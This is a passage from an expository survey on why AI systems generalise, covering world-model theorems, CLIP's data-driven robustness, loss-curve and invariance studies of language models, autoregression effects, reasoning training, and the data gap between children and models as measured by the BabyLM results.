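This is probably the most practical evidence for variety over quantity, because it comes from real rooms that differ in lighting, clutter and furniture. It is also narrow, because each system does one task. The researchers deliberately left out generalisation to new tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks. The robots also used a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images, and it did better than two alternatives. Thirty-two rooms may have been enough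 partly because this network had learned from many other scenes.

### Must a general agent have a model of the world?

While these experiments measure what systems do, Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved theorems about what a sufficiently general agent must have learned. They start from the observation that an agent can succeed in one situation with a habit that happens to work, but fewer habits work as the agent has to succeed in more kinds of situations.

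*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that if an agent keeps making good choices when its surroundings change, one can use the changes in its choices to reconstruct the causal model of the variables that matter to its decision. A causal model describes which things influence which others, so it can be used to predict what will happen if someone interferes. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and it can see a barometer. If it has learned only that low readings go with rain, it will carry the umbrella when someone pushes the needle down by hand. To choose well after every such interference, it must also learn that a low reading doesn't cause rain.

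The proof assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large family of changes, and that it is told what has changed. The changes must also affect which action is best. The agent's action must affect its own payoff but nothing else in the situation, just as carrying an umbrella does not alter the weather. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed model is approximate. The result holds regardless of the agent's training method or architecture.

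*General agents contain world models* (2025) is about agents that pursue many goals over many steps. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. An agent may push it ten times and can choose between two goals, that the door opens more than *k* times or that it opens at most *k* times. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 but "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. This switch shows that it treats the probability of the door opening as somewhere between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to about 0.69 to 0.70. Choices like these can be used to recover the probability of each result of each action, which is a model of how the environment works.

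The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent's chance of success must also be close to the best achievable for every goal up to a certain length. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent's failures get rarer. An agent whose goals involve only the next step doesn't need to learn the probabilities at all, only which action is best. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to cases that involve chance and in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

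Both theorems assume that an agent is competent and conclude that it has a model. They do not establish that broad data will make an agent competent, or how much data that would take, but they explain why success across many goals is better evidence of understanding than great success at one. KataGo became superhuman at its single goal, winning at Go, apparently without an accurate model of what happens to large rings of stones. Like every real system, it falls short somewhere of the competence the theorems assume, as its losses to the cyclic attack show.

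The theorems also don't specify what form the model takes. It need not be a separate part of the system, and the agent need not use it to imagine the future before acting. The 2025 paper argues only that the agent's internal activity must contain the information, since its choices depend on that activity. An agent could also satisfy the theorem by memorising a table of the right action for every goal and situation, although for any interesting environment the table would be impossibly large. Without a limit on storage, the theorem gives no reason to expect a compact rule rather than such a table.

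Richens and colleagues suggest looking for small sets of simple "universal" tasks, chosen so that an agent that can do them must have learned a model of its world. These tasks could then serve as training data. Developers now mostly seek variety by collecting as many different things as they can. With such a set, they would know which differences to look for.

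## Data compared with architecture and objective in large models

Developers of large models usually change the data, the architecture and the objective together, so it is rarely clear which change made a new model succeed. A few research groups have varied one factor at a time. Most of them found that the data mattered more than the architecture, but they tested objectives much less thoroughly and seldom measured the data's breadth.

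### CLIP and its captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Contrastive training makes the lists for an image and its own caption more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To name the object in a picture, CLIP compares the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. Earlier image classifiers learned from fixed category labels, most often those of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs.

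CLIP's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar images. On a new set of test photographs for ImageNet's categories, most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about 6. No earlier method had performed so well, and CLIP was new in using language, so the captions were a natural explanation. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation and four others in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

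Their measure, effective robustness, is

*ρ* = (accuracy on the new images) − *β*(accuracy on the original test)

where *β* gives the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same original score. If ordinary classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new images, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. The subtraction prevents a model from looking robust merely because it is more accurate on everything.

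| Possible cause | Comparison | Gain in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of images** | Random subsets of one collection, in earlier studies | None |
| **Captions in training** | The same photographs with captions or with category labels | Little or none |
| **Wording of the test sentences** | More than 100 combinations of templates and category names | Only where accuracy fell |
| **Contrastive objective** | Several contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet pictures alone | Little or none |
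| **Choice of images** | ImageNet or a collection from the photo site Flickr | Large |

To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the photographs with category labels, using the same image network for both. Both models fell on roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers, well short of CLIP.

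They then tried to get CLIP's robustness without its language training. They first trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without their captions. In a second stage, they trained it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. The resulting network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, and was about as robust. On this account, captions helped CLIP indirectly, by letting OpenAI gather a very varied set of images without having to label them consistently.

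Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse images caused the robustness. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the images caused it than that diversity did, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection also differ in other ways, and nobody increased the diversity of one collection step by step. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that their models were also much less accurate than the best CLIP models, and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

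### Comparing losses across texts

Language models allow a similar comparison. As a model trains, its prediction error, or loss, falls on ordinary web text and usually also on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting one loss against the other gives a curve. If two kinds of model follow the same curve, models of either kind with the same loss on web text will have about the same loss on the questions. If the curves differ, one kind will have a lower loss on the questions at the same loss on web text.

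Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, drew such curves from more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The curves had the form

*L*ᵧ ≈ *K* · (*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^*κ* + *E*ᵧ

Here *L*ₓ and *L*ᵧ are the losses on the two texts, and *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach. *K* and *κ* set the curve's steepness and bend. The researchers changed one feature of the training at a time and checked whether the curve shifted.

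Changing the training data shifted it substantially. Changing the architecture from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which works on a different principle, hardly did, and neither did changing the model's size or the length of text it could take in. The losses of models with about 420 million weights, after about 8 billion tokens of training, show the difference:

| Training data | Mamba, general text | Llama, general text | Mamba, test questions | Llama, test questions |
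|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted works | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architectures changed the average loss on the questions by at most 0.16. Switching Mamba's training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu changed it by 0.87, even though the two Mamba models did almost equally well on general text.

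These results show that the data determined what the models were good at, but not that broader data are better. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, so it is probably narrower than C4, which covers the web more indiscriminately. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage came from academic questions, which are closer to its content. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Mamba's loss was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 after training on C4. But the model trained on C4 did slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense.

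Architecture and size still matter. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, so it gets further along the curve, and a better architecture may get there with less computation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found only that these choices don't move the curve. They conclude that developers who want a robust, general model can choose an architecture for efficiency and concentrate on the data. That seems reasonable for models like theirs, but those were small, and on one set of science questions Mamba never did better than guessing. All the models also learned by predicting the next word, so the results don't cover other objectives.

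### Relative generalization invariance

Two models can have the same average loss and still find different things difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, looked for this by comparing how models' losses vary from one piece of text to another. For two models with weights *θ* and *θ*′, relative generalization invariance holds if

*L*(*θ*, *d*) − *L*(*θ*, *d*′) = *L*(*θ*′, *d*) − *L*(*θ*′, *d*′)

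for every pair of tokens *d* and *d*′, each with the text that comes before it. In other words, if one token is harder than another for the first model, it is harder by exactly the same amount for the second.

Suppose one token is "Paris", after "The capital of France is", and the other is "Tuesday", after "The meeting is on". Three imaginary models have these losses:

| | Loss on "Paris" | Loss on "Tuesday" | Difference |
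|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **Model B** | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| **Model C** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The invariance holds between A and B. B's loss is 0.1 lower on both tokens, so it gives each correct word about 1.1 times the probability that A does. C is worse than A on the geography token but better on the meeting token, so it has learned something different. The invariance can't hold perfectly between real models because a loss can't fall below zero. If A's loss on an easy word is already 0.05, B's can't be 0.1 lower.

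The researchers therefore measured how nearly it holds. They calculated each model's loss on many batches of text, subtracted the model's average from each, and compared the two sets of results, *a* and *b*, with a concordance coefficient:

*r* = 2 Cov(*a*, *b*) / (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*))

This equals 1 only if the two sets match exactly. If one model's losses on three batches are 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 and a second model's are 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3, *r* is 1. If the second model's losses are instead 2.7, 3.1 and 3.5, they rise and fall with the first model's but by twice as much, and *r* is 0.8.

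Zhang and colleagues first varied the optimiser, the rule that turns the measured slopes into changes to the weights. They trained a model with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using each of six optimisers. After 2,000 steps, the concordance between the model trained with Adam, the usual choice, and each of the others was above 0.95. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the models trained with Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser, differed by about 0.07 on nearly every batch. Models with up to 4.5 billion weights gave the same result.

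Moderate changes in architecture made little difference either. The researchers changed how the transformer keeps track of word order, limited how much of the preceding text it could use, and replaced some of its internal functions, and the concordance still rose above 0.95. It also rose above 0.95 when they halved the model's width, the number of values that represent each token at each layer, from 768 to 384. It did not at a width of 64, presumably because a model that small can't learn some of what the larger one learns.

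Next they changed the data, keeping one model on FineWeb and training the others on C4, scientific papers or computer code. With papers or code, the concordance stayed below 0.95 throughout, even when both models used the same optimiser. With C4, which comes from the web like FineWeb, the concordance rose fairly high for a while and then declined.

Some of this contrast comes from the size of the changes. Replacing web pages with code is a drastic change, while limiting how much earlier text a transformer can use is a modest one. A fairer test of architecture would include something as different from a transformer as code is from web pages, but all of these models were GPT-type transformers. The C4 result is probably the best evidence, because a fairly small change in the data still disrupted a pattern that held with every optimiser.

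The researchers also tested models trained on FineWeb on other kinds of text. Across different optimisers and two transformer designs, the concordance remained high on C4, was lower on papers and code, and never emerged on random strings of tokens. This is expected if inductive bias determines what the data leave open. On text like the training data, the examples largely determine a network's output, so different networks produce nearly the same results. Architecture and optimiser have more influence on unfamiliar text, where the examples determine less. Generality depends largely on how a model handles unfamiliar cases, so the high concordance on familiar text may make architecture look less important for generality than it is.

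During training, the models' patterns of losses grew more alike, while different optimisers produced weights and internal activity that grew less alike. Internal similarity therefore does not explain the agreement in losses. But the measurements averaged the loss over whole batches, which can hide disagreements about individual words. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, because most words in a passage are easy or unimportant. Two models with almost identical losses might differ on the one word that gives the answer to a sum.

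### Choosing data to change how a model generalises

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found large differences of this kind between checkpoints of a single model. In one test, the model sees a series of arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the pattern, such as 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the sequence gives the next number. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, got 81% of these pattern-breaking problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on standard tests stayed stable throughout training.

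The researchers call this mode-hopping, and they found it in other tests too. In one, the examples swap the labels on positive and negative film reviews, and the model has to follow the swapped labels despite what it has learned about reviews. Another test is to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

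Measurement noise doesn't seem to cause the jumps. They also appeared in the model's probabilities for the right answers, and one more training step barely changed those probabilities, even with an unusually large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. A checkpoint that did well on one set of reviews could still do badly on another, and the correlation between two well-known sets was only 0.43, so the model didn't gain or lose all of its understanding at once.

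Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods compete for a limited number of weights, and that the data in each stretch of training help determine which one the model uses. To test this, they continued training an intermediate version of OLMo3-32B on different selections from its own training data. One selection came from stretches of the original run after which the model did better at the sums, and another came from stretches after which it did worse. The model settled into the intended method with either selection, but kept switching between the two methods when the data were chosen at random.

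The architecture and objective stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the choice of data can change how a model generalises. The researchers call the result preliminary, and they tried it on only one test. They also selected the data by its effect on that test, so the experiment doesn't show which feature of the text helped or whether it would help elsewhere. It does suggest that breadth alone is not enough, because the original data came in random order from one broad mixture and the model still lost and regained a general method after trillions of tokens.

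On several tests, the smaller version, with 7 billion weights, used the superficial method throughout training, while the larger one often stopped using it. After equal amounts of computation, however, the larger model had no advantage.

### What transformers added

The strongest case for architecture is the replacement of recurrent networks by transformers after 2017. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, so it can't process the thousandth word of a passage until it has processed the 999 before it. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, because the whole passage is already available. This suits modern chips, which do many calculations in parallel, and it let developers train on far more text in the same time.

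This gain in efficiency also affects what a model can learn in practice. If one design can process ten times as much text on the same budget, its developer can train it on a much broader collection. Broad data and an efficient architecture are then both necessary for the result, and there is no sensible way to say how much of it is due to each.

Transformers also have an advantage over recurrent networks that more data wouldn't remove. A recurrent network's running summary has a fixed size, so it must eventually lose details. Suppose a passage lists 10,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers and then asks for one of them. Storing them all takes about 232,500 bits, at about 3.32 bits per digit. A network whose summary holds 100,000 bits can't keep them all, however much data it was trained on. A transformer keeps a separate record for each earlier word and can look back at the right one.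 This requires more computation, because the number of pairs of words to compare grows with the square of the length, from about half a million for 1,000 words to about 50 million for 10,000.

The ability to look back may be why the same bursty data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. But Mamba did about as well as Llama, a transformer, when trained on the same data, which limits how much of the overall improvement can be credited to transformers in particular. Like a recurrent network, Mamba carries forward a summary of fixed size, but it learns which information to keep and can be trained quickly on parallel hardware. The essential improvement may therefore have been the ability to learn efficiently from a huge amount of text, which more than one architecture can provide. However, the test questions were short, and a summary of fixed size would do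 the most harm with long, detailed inputs.

Architecture therefore seems to matter most when it prevents a network from learning or carrying out the general method. A transformer of width 64 is too small to match a larger one, just as the basic network in CoinRun never mastered the game even with unlimited levels. The evidence so far suggests that data matters more than architecture among designs without such an obstacle, at least on text similar to the training data.

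### Traces of next-word prediction

Neither *LLMs on the Line* nor the work on relative generalization tested the effect of the objective, because all their models learned to predict each word from the ones before it, which is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this objective influences everything a language model does. They borrow a method from biology that explains an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and come back for them, have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried seeds.

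For a language model, the problem was to predict web text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the question, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If only one answer fits, the second term has no effect. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect, so wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose the right answer seems to fit 10 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common. The model will then give the wrong answer 10 times the probability of the right one.

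They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. To make unlikely answers, the researchers replaced some words in ordinary sentences and shuffled the result, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 had much more trouble with these, and similar effects appeared in other tasks:

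| Task for GPT-4 | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Encode in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |

GPT-4's wrong answers are often fluent. When asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling does not explain the error. It could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which requires multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but in one example it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

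These results show that a model can have broad knowledge and still lack a general method for a simple task. They are weaker evidence about the objective, because the researchers did not compare GPT-4 with a model trained on the same text with a different objective. The weakness with rare tasks may come mostly from the data. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common on the web as a shift of 2, and a model trained with the same objective on text in which every shift was equally common would presumably handle them about equally well. The preference for likely answers depends on both the objective and the data, since the objective rewards a model for learning what is likely in the data.

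A better prompt can reduce the problem without any change to the weights. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates instructions from examples, reports larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. It suggests that the instructions helped models handle letters that shift past the end of the alphabet. The models could evidently do more of the general task than their first answers showed, which is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' statement that such tasks were harder for language models but not impossible.

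### Adding reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, allowed a rough test of a different objective. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, probably after ordinary pretraining, to reason through problems step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version.

OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, almost the same as its 100% with first letters, while earlier models had done much worse with second letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it generally wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only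 words that begin with "i", o1 was also better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order.

So adding a second objective seems to have weakened the effects of the first without eliminating them. The comparison isn't controlled, since OpenAI may have changed the data and the size of the model at the same time. Later models may also behave differently. Because OpenAI did not publish the problems it used, it is unclear whether o1 learned to reason in general or was trained on similar puzzles.

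If training on mathematics improved a model's work in law or medicine, the training objective could account for some of the generality that people attribute to broad data. Some benefit is plausible because rewarding correct solutions favours checking results, trying other approaches and dividing problems into parts, all of which are useful in almost any field.

Reinforcement learning can also be expected to have limits, because it can reward only what a model does. If a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of ten, then 16 attempts will include at least one success about 81% of the time, and training can make the successful approach more common. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 16 attempts will almost never produce anything to reward. A model with no knowledge of contract law has similarly low odds on most legal problems, however well it reasons about algebra, so it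 would first need text or practice from the field. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's view that reasoning models depend on what the underlying model knows about a field, and Ng's account of developers building separate practice environments for tasks such as browsing.

To measure one case of transfer from mathematics to science, Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B the same further training on mathematics. One checkpoint was from after 4.5 trillion tokens and the other from after 4.9 trillion. The earlier checkpoint, which had done better in the tests for mode-hopping, then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the later one scored 29.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the earlier checkpoint's margin over chance was more than twice as large. Transfer therefore depended heavily on the state of the model before the mathematics training,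 and in this case 400 billion more tokens of the same broad data reduced it.

However, this further training taught the models to imitate written solutions and did not use reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues chose this method because Ren and colleagues had found in 2026 that imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if the solutions contain high-quality reasoning and the model goes over them several times. If that is right, some of the transfer credited to the new objective may come from the reasoning in the new data. To separate the two, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one by imitation and one by reward, and test both in fields the problems did not cover.

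### LeCun's case against next-word prediction

Yann LeCun has long argued that systems which produce text one word at a time can't lead to human-level intelligence. In his best-known argument, each word has some small probability *e* of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still right is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

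If each word independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-word answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. McCoy and colleagues also list being unable to change text already produced as a weakness that comes from next-word prediction.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions don't fit current models well. A model that reasons before it answers can notice a mistake and write a correction, even though it can't delete the original words. If it catches nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of producing 1,000 words without an uncorrected error rises to about 37%. Errors also aren't independent or equally likely, because most words in a proof or a program follow easily from a few important decisions. Models have since produced research mathematics and finished long, unfamiliar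 games in ARC-AGI-3, which would be nearly impossible if their errors accumulated as the formula predicts.

That record seriously weakens the argument about errors, but it doesn't vindicate next-word prediction as a training objective. The formula concerns how a system produces its answers, so a model trained entirely by reward would have the same difficulty if it wrote one word at a time. The developers of the successful models also used reinforcement learning after pretraining, so they evidently found prediction alone insufficient.

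LeCun's other main complaint is that text contains too little information about the physical world. This is an argument about data, and training a model to predict video could address it. But he also objects to predicting every pixel, because a system would waste effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He would rather train it to predict an abstract representation of what happens next, which can omit such details. This is a real alternative objective, and success in mathematics and programming is not much evidence against it, since neither requires a model to predict how physical objects will move.

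## General ability from little or narrow data

A child learns a language, and much else, from a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train a language model, so at least one kind of learner can become general with little data. It is less clear whether a child's data are also narrow, or whether a child starts with something that an untrained network lacks.

### The size of the gap

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, which would make 36 to 126 million by age 18. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, assumes a higher figure in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). At 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, someone awake 16 hours a day would encounter about 210 million by 18. The largest models train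 on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is true at the top of that range. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 50,000 times as much as a person.

Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. The figures for the strategy game StarCraft II come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay that argues most of the apparent gap disappears on closer inspection.

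| Skill | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | About 40 to 210 million words by 18 | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| **StarCraft II** | Under a year of play to become competitive | About 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of self-play |
| **Driving** | About 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of growing up | At least 1,000 times as much, even counting the 16 years |

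Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much in recent years. He thinks they have mostly broadened the data and raised its quality, and he points to the companies that hire experts to produce training examples, with adverts for tasks such as turning old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

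Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the same complaint in November 2025, when he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

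None of these figures measures breadth. A hundred million words could cover many subjects, and the web text used to train language models is very repetitive. Sutskever came closest to an argument against breadth when he recalled that, at five, he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. He said that a five-year-old spends most of the time in their parents' house and so has very low data diversity. He immediately added that evolution might explain this.

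### Models trained on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes 100 million words as close to what a person might encounter in the first 13 years. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles.

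The main grammar test in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge presents pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So a language model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of what the test measures.

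The same models did worse than both Llama and people on broader tests of language understanding. On a test of common-sense knowledge, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also could not reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a transformer that support this in-context learning developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Training on as much text as a child encounters therefore gave these models much of a child's grammar but little of a child's adaptability.

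The competition also shows how much the training method can matter when data are scarce. The organisers trained two older designs on the same collections, making ten passes through each. GPT-2 is a standard transformer that learns to predict the next word. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, has a modified architecture and also learns to fill in missing words.

| Average score on language tasks | 10 million words | 100 million words |
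|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| **GPT-BERT, mostly filling in words** | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| **Best new entry in 2025** | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Its architecture and objective together more than made up for having a tenth of the data, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, and the organisers describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline. This qualifies the finding that data matter more than architecture in larger models. Charpentier and colleagues also found that the best new entries changed the objective or the architecture. Arranging the text from easy to hard was the most popular approach, but it did not produce the best models.

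Researchers disagree about how childlike any of this is. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the earlier rounds had argued that people can keep learning from sentences they remember, but Bazin and colleagues found no justification for this in the organisers' papers. Entrants can also choose their own text. The original 2024 winner took a third of its words from the BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, which a large language model wrote. It may therefore have benefited indirectly from the trillions of words used to train that larger model.

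Bazin and colleagues compared results from several studies and found that models trained on realistic collections of text generally did worse than people on grammar tests. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects. They take these results as a sign that children and language models learn in importantly different ways.

### What evolution could have supplied

One reply is that newborns already have innate biases that help them learn. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children consistently arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must have innate constraints specific to language. In machine-learning terms, evolution would have given children an inductive bias that makes up for the missing data. BabyLM models have no built-in grammar, so their success on many constructions is evidence, though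 not strong evidence, that language-specific constraints are unnecessary. It doesn't count against more general innate biases.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on prior knowledge. In a platform game, players assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. The researchers replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders and platforms, and made similar things look different. When they masked the main cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players said they resorted to memorising moves. A reinforcement-learning agent tested on a smaller version was largely unaffected by the loss of meaningful objects, because it had never used that knowledge.

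The experiment shows that it is unfair to compare an adult's first hour at a game with a new network's first hour. It does not show how much of the adult's prior knowledge comes from evolution and how much from childhood, though some of it, such as what a key does, must be learned.

Genes can also store only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. The essay estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion connections between cells, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for every 25,000 connections. Patel concludes that evolution can't have done the equivalent of setting a model's weights. He thinks evolution probably found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

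That still leaves plenty of room for a useful bias, since a general rule can be very short. An innate reward for curiosity, for example, might take little space. The essay notes that Agent57, a DeepMind system rewarded for novelty, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some whose ordinary rewards are too rare to learn from.

Sutskever grants that evolution may explain why people are good at seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts that it explains people's ability at mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He thinks that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because mathematics may use much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and imagining movement.

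Patel adds that evolution doesn't explain why a model still needs so much teaching after pretraining, since an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The essay replies that a pretrained model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, or a new programming tool from its manual. Both points seem right, because they concern different kinds of learning. A model's weights don't change when it learns something in a conversation, so unlike a person, it doesn't keep what it learned.

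### Whether a child's experience is richer than it looks

Another reply is that word counts are a poor measure of what a child receives. Lampinen suggests that the richness of human experience may explain much of the remaining gap. He mentions sound, gesture and shared attention, as well as evidence that linking sentences to meanings helps a network learn grammar. He also notes that children can act on the world before they can say much about it, whereas language tends to dominate even in models that also learn from images.

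According to this reply, breadth matters, but it can come from varied experience of a few things. A child may spend five years in a few rooms, yet see the same cup from thousands of angles, drop it, hide it and hear people talk about it. Hill and colleagues' agents combined words better after walking around the objects, which suggests that this sort of variation can help.

Counting sensory input narrows the data gap between people and models, but how much depends on the counting method. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which means the largest models still train on 100 to 10,000 times as much. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the sensory stream of a 12-year-old plausibly matches or exceeds a model's entire training set. Much of that stream repeats from one moment to the next, so its raw size probably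 overstates what a child could learn from it.

The main evidence against this reply is that people born blind or deaf have general intelligence. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual, a figure he says he didn't check. If so, people born blind do without nearly all of it. This counts heavily against the idea that general intelligence depends on the quantity of sensation, but less against Lampinen's view. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people, and may get most of the variety that matters from these experiences.

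The organisers of BabyLM have also tried adding pictures. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the image category beat the organisers' own models. In 2025, the only new entry in that category scored 49.0 on language tasks, well below the text-only GPT-BERT. But captioned photographs are very different from a child's experience, and Charpentier and colleagues think the ready-made image features they supplied may have held the models back. BabyLM (2026) dropped the separate image category and allowed images in the main ones.

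Children can also choose what to learn about, which a model in pretraining can't. Finding a material's melting point to within one degree, in a range of 1,024 degrees, takes 10 tests if each one is at the middle of the remaining range, but about 2,000 on average if the temperatures are random. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says this kind of advantage could in theory explain the entire gap, but probably doesn't, because the things children choose to explore don't seem especially informative.

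### Larger networks and imagined practice

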